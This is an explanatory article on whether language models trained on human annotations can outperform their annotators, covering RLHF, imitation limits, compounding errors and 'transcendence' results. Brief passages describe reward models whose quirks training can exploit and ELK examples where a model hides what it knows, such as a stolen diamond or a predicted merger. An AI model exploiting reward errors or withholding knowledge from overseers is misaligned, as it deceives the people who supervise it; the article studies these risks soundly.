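# Can AI models outperform the people whose annotations train them?

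## What do human annotations teach a model, and what counts as outperforming the annotators?

Human annotations are material that people produce to train an AI model, such as instructions, example answers, labels, or judgments about which of two outputs is better. Much of the literature calls annotators labelers or raters. Chatbot developers use annotations to turn a system that only continues text into one that answers requests. Annotators make mistakes and have limited skill, which raises the question of whether a model trained on their work can become better at that work than they are. The answer depends on how the training uses the annotations and on what "better than the annotators" means.

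Annotation is paid work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The work has since grown and shifted toward specialists. Mercor, which recruits people to train AI, says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They grade AI-written financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics, and advertised pay ranges from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

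### One task in four forms

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's language model of the same name, includes an example of an annotation. An annotator wrote an instruction asking for a poem to help someone remember the first ten chemical elements, with one line for each. The same annotator then wrote the poem, in which helium fills balloons and neon lights up signs. The poem is a demonstration, an annotation that shows the task being done.

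The other two forms, labels and comparisons, don't require the annotator to write a poem. To label a poem, she reads it and records something about it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an output met a constraint in the instruction (here, one line per element). To compare two poems, she reads both and picks the better one. Touvron and colleagues also asked how much better it was, on a four-step scale that ended at "negligibly better/unsure". InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

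A demonstration shows the model every word of one acceptable answer. A comparison of two answers gives it far less information, but an annotator who cannot rhyme can still choose the better of two poems.

### From base model to chatbot

Training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Llama 2 was trained this way on two trillion tokens. The resulting model has learned a lot about chemistry and poetry, but has no particular tendency to respond to a request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the largest Llama 3.1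 base model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model given the further training described below, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the same next-token training on demonstrations, so that the annotator's answer becomes more probable after the annotator's request. Touvron and colleagues stopped after collecting 27,540 such annotations.

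Developers next train a reward model, another network that takes a request and a response and returns a single number. Annotators compare outputs from the fine-tuned model, and training pushes the number for the response they prefer above the number for the one they reject. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for this purpose.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from each score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned version, because a reward model only approximates human judgment and heavy optimization exploits its errors. They used 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage, so the annotators' preferences could shape those answers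 only through the model's earlier training and the reward model's scores. A newer variant replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

Llama 2 can hardly have learned its chemistry from some thousands of demonstrations. More plausibly, they taught it to answer a request for a poem with a poem. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, in which later training draws out and amplifies what the base model can already do rather than teaching it something new. A stronger claim, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities before any annotation, and then learns only what format to answer in. Lambert rejects the stronger claim because reinforcement learning on mathematics can give a base model long chains of reasoning that help on other problems too. He expects even the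 elicitation view to hold only where the later training is light. To the extent that it does hold, the model's knowledge of chemistry need not be limited to what its annotators know.

### Imitation and interpretation

The poem about the elements has a weak line. It names oxygen in parentheses, and the reader learns only that the air contains less of it than nitrogen. What should a model learn from this line?

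Imitation means training a model to reproduce the annotators' outputs, so the oxygen line counts as correct, like any other. The model's training error falls as it assigns the line a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations works this way, which is why Touvron and colleagues see the best annotators' writing ability as a limit on what it can achieve.

To interpret the poem is to treat it as evidence of what the annotator wanted. She evidently wanted the elements in order, one per line, each with something memorable about it. A base model has already learned rhyme and chemistry. Once training has identified her aim, the model can use what it learned to write an oxygen line that serves that aim better than hers did.

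Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this idea into mathematics, with robots in mind. They assume a hidden reward r, a number for how good each outcome is by the person's own lights. They then treat whatever the person does as a choice c from a set of options C, made roughly in line with that reward. In the simplest case, where each option is itself an outcome:

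P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best option. If two poems differ in reward by one point, she prefers the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from her choice, raising the probability of rewards that would have made that choice likely and lowering the probability of the others. Because the formula allows for her errors, the best poem under the inferred reward may not be the one she wrote.

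The same equation covers several kinds of annotation. C contains the two poems on the screen when she compares them, and every poem she could have written when she gives a demonstration, so her choice in a demonstration rules out much more. An instruction needs an extra step because a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues map it to the behaviors that would satisfy it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this approach to model demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

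Jeon and colleagues point out, however, that nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, and a wrong guess about it can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. Suppose the annotator couldn't find a rhyme for a better line about oxygen. A learner that assumes she chose among all possible poems will take the limp line as a sign of her taste.

A model can learn either to imitate annotators or to interpret what they want, whether it trains on demonstrations or comparisons. A reward model that predicts annotators' verdicts can pick up their quirks along with their standards, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that training then gives models an incentive to exploit those quirks. Ordinary training on written answers may produce a model that does more than copy. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers a model trained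 only on questions that people can answer reliably. Both "predict how a human would answer" and "answer honestly, as well as you can" fit that data, but the two rules give different answers to questions that a human could not have answered alone.

"What was meant" is also ambiguous, because annotators often have to interpret someone else's intent. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt, and acknowledge that the annotator's reading may differ from what the user wanted. A model could therefore infer the annotator's intention perfectly and still be wrong about the user's.

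### Four yardsticks

A claim that a model outperforms its annotators could mean that it does better than the average annotator, the best one, or the annotators' pooled answer, such as a majority vote. It could also mean that the model comes closer than the annotators did to the ground truth, the correct answer, which may differ from the answers they gave.

Pooling is common practice. When Touvron and colleagues evaluated safety, three annotators judged each response and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, answer questions with two possible answers. They work independently and are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

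| Who is right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6% |
| A and B only | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 8.4% |
| A and C only | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 14.4% |
| B and C only | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 22.4% |
| Majority right | 78.8% |

The average annotator is right 70% of the time. A model that learned to always give the majority answer would beat that by almost nine points but would still be less accurate than C. This is because when A and B agree against C, C is right more often (9.6% of all questions) than they are (8.4%). Anyone who knew the three track records would therefore do better to follow C than the majority.

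A small change would make the vote beat all three. If C were right 75% of the time, the vote would be right 76.5% of the time. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) uses formal definitions to make the general point that the pooled answer's error can be larger or smaller than the best person's.

Cunningham also defines a stricter best-annotator test, which compares the model on each question with whoever did best on that question. At least one of A, B and C is right on 97.6% of questions. A model that scored 85% would beat the average, the vote and C, but on at least one question in eight it would be wrong where some annotator was right.

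This arithmetic relies on the annotators making independent errors. If they all learned the same falsehood at school, they share a systematic error that no amount of voting can remove.

Some tasks barely have a ground truth. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the judgments it collected often had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs were similar. Cunningham argues that on some tasks human judgment is the standard. A sentence means what people take it to mean, and in content moderation the "correct" decision is typically a majority vote of paid raters or the considered view of a senior employee. On such tasks, a model can outperform individual raters by being more consistent, but it cannot outperform the judgment that defines the right answer.

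### The annotators on a better day

C's score of 80% reflects working conditions, perhaps two minutes per question and no reference books. With an hour and a library, C might reach 95%. A model that scores 85% would then outperform C's annotations in the dataset, but not what C could do with more time and references.

The gap can arise in several ways. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), on recognizing social influence in text, suggests that annotators' competence can grow during the job, particularly if they were already experts. Early annotations would then understate what the same people could do by the end. The wording of the question also matters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that people may answer less accurately when asked directly whether they prefer A or B than when asked in light of a relevant argument. Effort and incentives also differ. Cunningham notes that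 in summarization research the raters had explicit rubrics, while the people who wrote the human summaries had, as far as he could tell, no incentive to meet them.

The far end of this scale is a person who makes no mistakes. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* defines an idealized human who draws the right probabilistic conclusions from everything observed and answers in plain language. The hope is to train a model toward that person's answers and away from the error-prone approximations that real people give. Interpreting annotations therefore involves a choice, since "what the annotator meant" could refer to her considered view after an hour's thought or to something closer to this ideal.

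### Supervising a more capable model

These distinctions matter most when the model is more capable than the people supervising it. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives the example of an AI that buys a stock because it expects a merger. The owner would want to know about the merger, but if no person has predicted it, no annotator can include it in the training data. A model that has learned to give the answers a person would give will then leave out the merger, even though it used that prediction to trade.

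The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a starker case, from a contest on getting models to report what they have learned (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). People watch a diamond on a pedestal through a camera. In one scenario the diamond stays put, and in the other it disappears but the camera image doesn't change. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a model that simulates a human viewer answers yes in both scenarios. A model that reports what actually happened answers yes in the first and no in the second. The two models give the same answer whenever the camera shows what happened, so annotations from those cases cannot distinguish them.

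## Why would copying annotators hold a model to their level?

A model that imitated an annotator perfectly would make her mistakes as often as she does. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that perfectly copies a group of people cannot outperform the best of them.

### From training error to average quality

Suppose k annotators answer questions, and each question x goes to one of them at random. Annotator i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). The answers in the dataset then follow a mixture m of the annotators' distributions:

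m(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

Training measures error by cross-entropy. If q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to an answer, cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y | x) over the answers that annotators actually wrote. It splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of m + KL(m ‖ q)

The entropy of m measures how much the annotators' answers vary, and training doesn't change it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution q is from the mixture m. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals m. Training error is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the annotators do.

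Training a model to copy annotators penalizes it for being right more often than its data. Suppose two annotators answer the same two-choice questions, and on every question one has a 60% chance of being right and the other 80%. Then 70% of the answers in the dataset are right. A model that puts 70% of its probability on the right answer has a cross-entropy of 0.611. Cross-entropy rises to 0.639 if the model puts 80% there, and to 1.389 at 99%, because the model then gives only 1% probability to the wrong answers that make up 30% of the data.

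Now let r(x, y) be the score of an answer. The model's expected score on a question is the sum of m(y | x) · r(x, y) over all answers. This is linear in m, which means that averaging the annotators' distributions averages their scores too. If Rᵢ is annotator i's average score over all the test questions, then:

model's score = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest Rᵢ

The model's score is an average of the annotators' scores, so it cannot exceed the best annotator's score. In the example, the annotators score 60 and 80, and the model scores 70. The model would match the best annotator only if all the annotators were equally good.

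The same reasoning applies to poems and essays. A language model writes one token at a time, but the probabilities of the tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so a model that fits each next token perfectly also fits whole answers perfectly. If the two annotators wrote poems worth 60 and 80 points, half of the model's poems would be like the first annotator's and half like the second's, rather than blends worth 70.

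### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on every annotator covering the same questions equally. Suppose one annotator is right on 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of poetry questions, and the other has the reverse scores. Each averages 70% on an even mix, and so does a model trained on randomly assigned questions. If each annotator answers only the questions in their stronger subject, the model scores 90%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uneven assignment could let a model beat every annotator, and leave the analysis to future work. Even then, the model's score on any single question is a weighted average of the annotators' scores, so it cannot pass Cunningham's stricter test of beating whoever would do best on that question. Uneven assignment can also lower the model's score. If the 60% annotator in the first example works faster and supplies three quarters of the answers,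 the model drops to 65%.

The proof also assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can fit any function. Neither is true of real fine-tuning. After Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on demonstrations, most of the model's behavior still came from the base model, which might be better or worse than the annotators at a given task. Sparse data also distort the target. When a request has only one demonstration, ordinary fine-tuning treats it as the only right answer and suppresses valid alternatives, as Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the demonstration in its prompt and predicts each next token of the answer. The student sees only the original request, and training moves its predictions toward the teacher's. The demonstration keeps the answer correct, while the model's prior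 knowledge preserves plausible alternatives. On Qwen and Llama models, this gave higher accuracy on the new task than ordinary fine-tuning and generally did less damage to other abilities.

A third premise is that the developer samples from the learned distribution without altering it. In the two-annotator example, lowering the sampling temperature until the model always gives its most probable answer would raise its score from 70% to 100%, because the right answer is the more probable one on every question.

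The last premise is that test conditions resemble training conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that their theory would have to drop this assumption to cover reasoning, or new combinations of familiar elements. When a question is unlike anything the annotators answered, the data don't determine what the model will do. It may draw on its earlier training and do better than the annotators would have, or it may fail where they would have managed.

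The proof is sound, then, but it is about an idealized copy. How closely real models resemble that copy is an empirical question.

### Llama 2's version of the cap

Touvron and colleagues made a practical version of this argument in 2023. In their experience, even proficient annotators wrote very differently from one another, and a model fine-tuned on their answers learned the full range, including the badly written ones. They added that the model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". The proof implies that a model that reproduces the full range should perform lower than that cap, at the level of the average annotator.

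Other details in the Llama 2 report are consistent with the cap. Touvron and colleagues got better results when they replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with several thousand better ones, as one would expect if average data quality matters. Data from different annotation vendors also produced markedly different models. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the fine-tuned model, the model's answers were often competitive, so they moved annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons, which they credit for language models' ability to surpass human writers. These observations come from one project and are not a controlled test of the cap.

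### Copying a stronger model

Under the cap, a copy can at best match its source, and it may fall short. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, with ChatGPT as the demonstrator in place of human annotators. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

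About 70 crowd workers then compared the largest imitation model with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall, coding and math, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. More data of the same kind didn't help, while a larger base model did.

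The results on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge drawn from Wikipedia, show how much the choice of data mattered. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The broad data were the online conversations. The targeted data were about 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, and training on them closed more than half of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT.

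The models did learn ChatGPT's style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second sample from ChatGPT (83%). In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm with ChatGPT's usual overview, numbered points and summary, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors.

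Gudibande and colleagues think the copies fell short because their base models had learned far less from the web than ChatGPT had, and because the imitation data were perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. They also warn that imitating a better model can train a weaker one to guess, because it learns to state facts it doesn't know. A human annotator may instead know less than the base model, in which case copying her trains the model to leave out what she doesn't know.

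The study acknowledges that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, and that the experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning on simply collected data. Later work is more favorable to imitation. *SoFT* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a way to transfer reasoning from verified demonstrations, especially ones that write out the intermediate steps, and cites DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as cases where smaller models learned to reason from stronger ones. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses it as the first stage after pretraining, to teach skills including reasoning and software engineering. Some practitioners still give it a smaller role. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, and leaves taste and judgment to other methods.

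Much of this disagreement comes from treating all demonstrations alike. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper, argue that the effect of fine-tuning depends on where the demonstrations come from. They look at the ratio

p_demo(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

which compares how often the demonstrations contain a response with how often the base model would produce it. If the base model already produces the response now and then, Li and Liu count fine-tuning as elicitation. If the base model practically never produces it, the ratio explodes, and fine-tuning has to extend what the model can reach. Worked solutions from a stronger system can do this. But if no demonstration shows a behavior, the training objective provides no signal for discovering it, and this is the real force of the cap. Imitation can spread a skill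 that is somewhere in the data, but it does not search for a better one.

Eliciting a skill that a model already has can take very little information. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to get good performance from a model that has had only pretraining. They built short programs that adapt a model with a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters, and measured the programs' length in bits. On grade-school math problems, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the skill must have come mostly from pretraining. A control with the smaller Olmo3-7B supports this.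 The best score from any program was 67.6% when the model was pretrained, but 1.1% when it started from random parameters.

This bears on Lambert's case against the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, he reads the hypothesis as predicting that performance should level off after very little fine-tuning. They agree with him that it often doesn't. A 151-kilobyte program took Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues suspect that reaching the model's full potential would take considerably more information. Their version of the hypothesis claims only that it takes little information to reach high performance, not the highest possible performance.

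A model may therefore be better at a skill than the people who wrote its examples, but only while there are too few examples to override what the base model knows. By the proof's reasoning, a model trained on a growing number of flawed demonstrations would drift toward its annotators' average.

### When small errors compound

An imitator can also perform worse than everyone it copied. In the proof, the model fits its annotators perfectly, but a real model makes small errors, and on a long task each error can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length.

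A model that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver is trained mostly on views from the middle of the lane, because that is where a good driver keeps the car. After a small steering error, the model's view of the road is one that hardly appears in its data, so it is more likely to err again. The driver would have known how to recover, but she never had to do so in the recordings.

Suppose the task has T steps, each costing at most 1 if it goes wrong, and that the model departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε per step in situations the demonstrator would meet. The chance of at least one departure is then at most Tε. In the worst case the model never gets back on track, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

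model's cost ≤ demonstrator's cost + T²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example close to how language models work. A model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it predicts from its own output. If the sequence strictly alternates, one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip puts the model back in step. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes over 10 steps and about 29 over 100 steps. If each slip affected only its own step, the expected numbers of mistakes would be 0.1 and 1.

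Their remedy is to let the model attempt the task, ask the demonstrator what she would have done at each point, and retrain the model on all the data so far. If u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the loss when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the extra loss is now roughly uTε. When she can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the extra loss can again grow quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can query the demonstrator during training.

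More recent theory is less pessimistic about ordinary imitation. Earlier work had mostly counted mismatched actions, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed training with cross-entropy, the measure used to train language models. They found that the shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, one set of parameters governs every step, and the model can represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with task length once rewards were scaled to be comparable across lengths. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

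However, Foster and colleagues proved that when demonstrators' choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless mistakes are recoverable. Annotators who write as differently from one another as Meta's did fall into this harder case.

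## When does imitation alone beat every annotator?

Disagreement among annotators makes them harder to imitate over a long task, but on a single question it can let a model trained only to imitate them outperform them all. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. The model can cancel out errors that annotators make independently, draw on whichever annotator knows the subject, or combine facts when no single annotator knows them all.

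### Canceling independent errors

Suppose a question has four options, and every annotator picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly is right 40% of the time, as the proof of the cap requires. The developer can improve on this without any more training by lowering the sampling temperature, T. If the model gives option y the probability q(y), it now picks y with probability

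q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(y′)^(1/T), summing over every option y′

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Setting T to 0.5 squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the right option and 0.04 for each of the three wrong ones. The right option's share is then 0.16 / 0.28, or about 57%. As T approaches zero, the model always takes its top choice, which here is always right.

Now suppose one wrong option is a popular misconception that gets 40% of the answers, while the correct option gets 35% and the other two get 12.5% each.

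| Temperature | Right, with scattered errors | Right, with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 21% |
| Always the top choice | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature a little still helps, because the two unpopular options lose probability first. Lowering it further shifts probability from the correct answer to the misconception. A model that always picks its most likely answer is wrong every time, although its annotators were right more than a third of the time.

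Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a perfect imitator of the annotators can beat the best of them at a low enough temperature if, and only if, always choosing the imitator's most probable answer would beat her. They compare this to an implicit majority vote. It can work even with a single annotator because, if her mistakes are random, her most frequent answer is better than her answer on any given occasion.

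Imitation can also beat every annotator when each one is usually wrong. Suppose annotator A is right 40% of the time and picks X the rest of the time, while annotator B is right 40% of the time and picks Y the rest of the time. In their combined answers, the right option is the most common, with 40% against 30% each for X and Y.

Abreu and colleagues tested this on invented facts. They took the structure of a database of real facts and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so that the facts could not have been in any model's training data. Each fact links two entities, as in "the employer of Mara Voss is Tellin Bank". They created simulated experts, each with a personal version of the database. A set share of an expert's facts was right, and the rest each had one entity swapped for a wrong one of the same type, such as one country for another. Abreu and colleagues then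 fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million short paragraphs written by the experts.

With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. About 20 experts were right about any given fact, while the other 80 spread their errors across many different entities.

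These facts came up many times in the training text, whereas most real datasets have only one or a few answers to each question. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Who Said What* that errors can cancel even when each example has only one label. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and changed each label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They did this once, before training, so each image kept the same label throughout. A network trained on labels that were wrong half the time misread 2.29% of new digits, compared with 1.01% for a network trained on correct labels. A network trained on labels that were wrong 80% of the time misread 8.23%.

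The network could do this because thousands of images look alike. When 80% of the labels on images of a seven are wrong, 20% still say "seven" and about 9% name each of the other digits. Labels this noisy carry much less information than correct ones. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 of them should be worth about 1,150 correct labels, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. They also state that all of this depends on the teacher's errors being random.

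### A chess model stronger than its players

Chess is a harder test, because real people made the mistakes and a game involves many decisions in a row. Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models, called ChessFormer, on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text listed each game's moves and result, but didn't include ratings, a picture of the board or the rules of chess.

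Each model was rated on 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded the highest rating in their training data only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature tested.

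Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much the lower temperature helped the 1000 model. Compared with temperature 1, it raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. These results fit the idea that weak players may play reasonable moves until one serious blunder loses the game. If different players blunder in different places, the most common move usually avoids the blunder.

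After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so the model can rarely just pick the most common recorded move. As with the digits, it has to treat similar cases alike. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations grouped positions by features such as which side was winning.

The researchers suggest that the third model failed because its data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. To check this explanation, they measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Variation was highest in the data capped at a rating of 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

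This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. The evidence comes from only three models, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. The same results could also arise if a rating of about 1500 were the limit for a model of this size that can't see the board. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

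### Drawing on whoever knows the subject

People who don't know a subject often share the same wrong ideas about it, and lowering the temperature then makes the model's answers worse. The model can still do well if those people write little about the subject and experts write a lot.

Take again the chemistry and poetry annotators, who are each right on 90% of questions in their stronger subject and 50% in the other, or 70% overall. If each writes 80% of the answers in their stronger subject, then 82% of the answers in the data are right, and a perfect copy scores 82% at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two annotators a and b, a copy sampled this way can beat both only if

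average of [rₐ(x) − r_b(x)] · [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is annotator a's expected score on question x, and g(a | x) is the share of answers to x that come from a. In words, the annotator who is better on a question has to be the one who tends to answer it.

A second experiment with the invented facts varied how far the experts kept to what they knew. The database was divided into 5,000 clusters, each a possible area of expertise. An expert who had a share s of a cluster's facts right wrote down each fact in it with probability αs + (1 − α). An expert who knew 2% of a cluster therefore wrote about 2% of its facts when α was 1, and about 22%, nearly all of them wrong, when α was 0.8. Accuracy rose steadily as α went from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, it came close to 100%, even when each expert knew only 1% of the database.

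The restraint needed depends on how many annotators are wrong. Suppose one of ten annotators is a chemist, and the other nine share a misconception about some reaction. If all ten answer equally often, 90% of the answers are wrong. The chemist's answer becomes the most common only if she writes about the reaction more than nine times as often as each of the others.

People tend to write on the web about what they know. Cunningham says this is why a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. It also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. He expects imitation to do worse than the average person on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate.

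If the data record who gave each answer, a model can also learn which annotators are more reliable. Guan and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Their baseline network learned the doctors' average opinion, and it disagreed with a panel of three retina specialists on 23.8% of test images. They then trained a network to predict each doctor's grade separately. Averaging its predictions cut the error to 21.9%, and giving more weight to some of the modeled doctors cut it to 20.6%. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further gain, so in this case the doctors' general reliability mattered more than their skill with particular kinds of image. These results compare the networks only with each other, so they don't show whether any network beat the doctors.

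### Combining what no one holds together

Choosing the right annotator cannot help with a question that none of them can answer. Cunningham's mathematical model shows how a computer that imitates the annotators might still answer it. In the model, a question is a set of features, each marked plus or minus, and every feature has a hidden weight. The answer is the sum of the plus features' weights minus the sum of the minus features' weights. People estimate the weights from questions whose answers they have seen. They then write down their own answers, and the computer estimates the weights from those.

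Suppose the weights are 5, 2 and 1:

| Features | True answer | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 8 | A and B |
| + − + | 4 | A only |
| + + − | 6 | B only |
| + − − | 2 | Nobody |

Flipping the second feature lowers the answer by 4, so A knows the second weight is 2. B knows in the same way that the third weight is 1. Neither can answer the last question, because each knows only one of these two weights. A computer that learns from both people's notes has both weights and calculates the answer as 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

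This works only if A and B write down what they have seen and nothing else. Suppose they know the same things as before but also write down their guesses for every other question. A knows that the first and third weights add up to 6 but not what each one is, so she assumes both are 3. B likewise assumes 3.5 for each of the first two weights. Cunningham conjectures that the computer would then learn the average of their beliefs, which mixes each person's knowledge with the other's guesses. The averaged weights are 3.25, 2.75 and 2, so the computer would answer −1.5 to the last question instead of 2. It would also answer 2.5 to A's own question, where A knows that the answer is 4, and 4 instead of 6 to B's.

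Combining facts is harder for real language models than this arithmetic suggests. In Abreu and colleagues' third experiment, each simulated expert knew a single cluster of facts, and the test questions needed two facts from different clusters. For example, a question might ask where Mara Voss's employer has its headquarters, when one expert knows who employs her and another knows where that company is based. To teach the format, the training data included 80,000 two-step facts, each of which a single expert could have written.

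The model was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the two-step questions correctly. A simple shortcut, guessing the entity of the right type that most often goes with the second relation, would have scored 20%. Adding more two-step examples to the training data steadily improved the score, and rewording the single facts in various ways raised it to 37%.

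Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Once the model has named Tellin Bank, what remains is an ordinary question that some expert could have answered. It can therefore combine the facts by drawing on the right expert for each step.

Greater scale does not easily remove the difficulty for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models with eight billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, named other people born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. The models did not have to recall any facts, because the prompt contained them all. Guessing would score 33%. The best models scored about 50%, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.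 This limit matters much less for today's leading models, because they usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Patterns that the annotators missed

Abreu and colleagues note that their three routes leave out discovery. Cunningham's model has room for it, because a computer may start with different assumptions from people and so see a pattern in their data that they overlooked. (He also lists tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge something but cannot put into words.)

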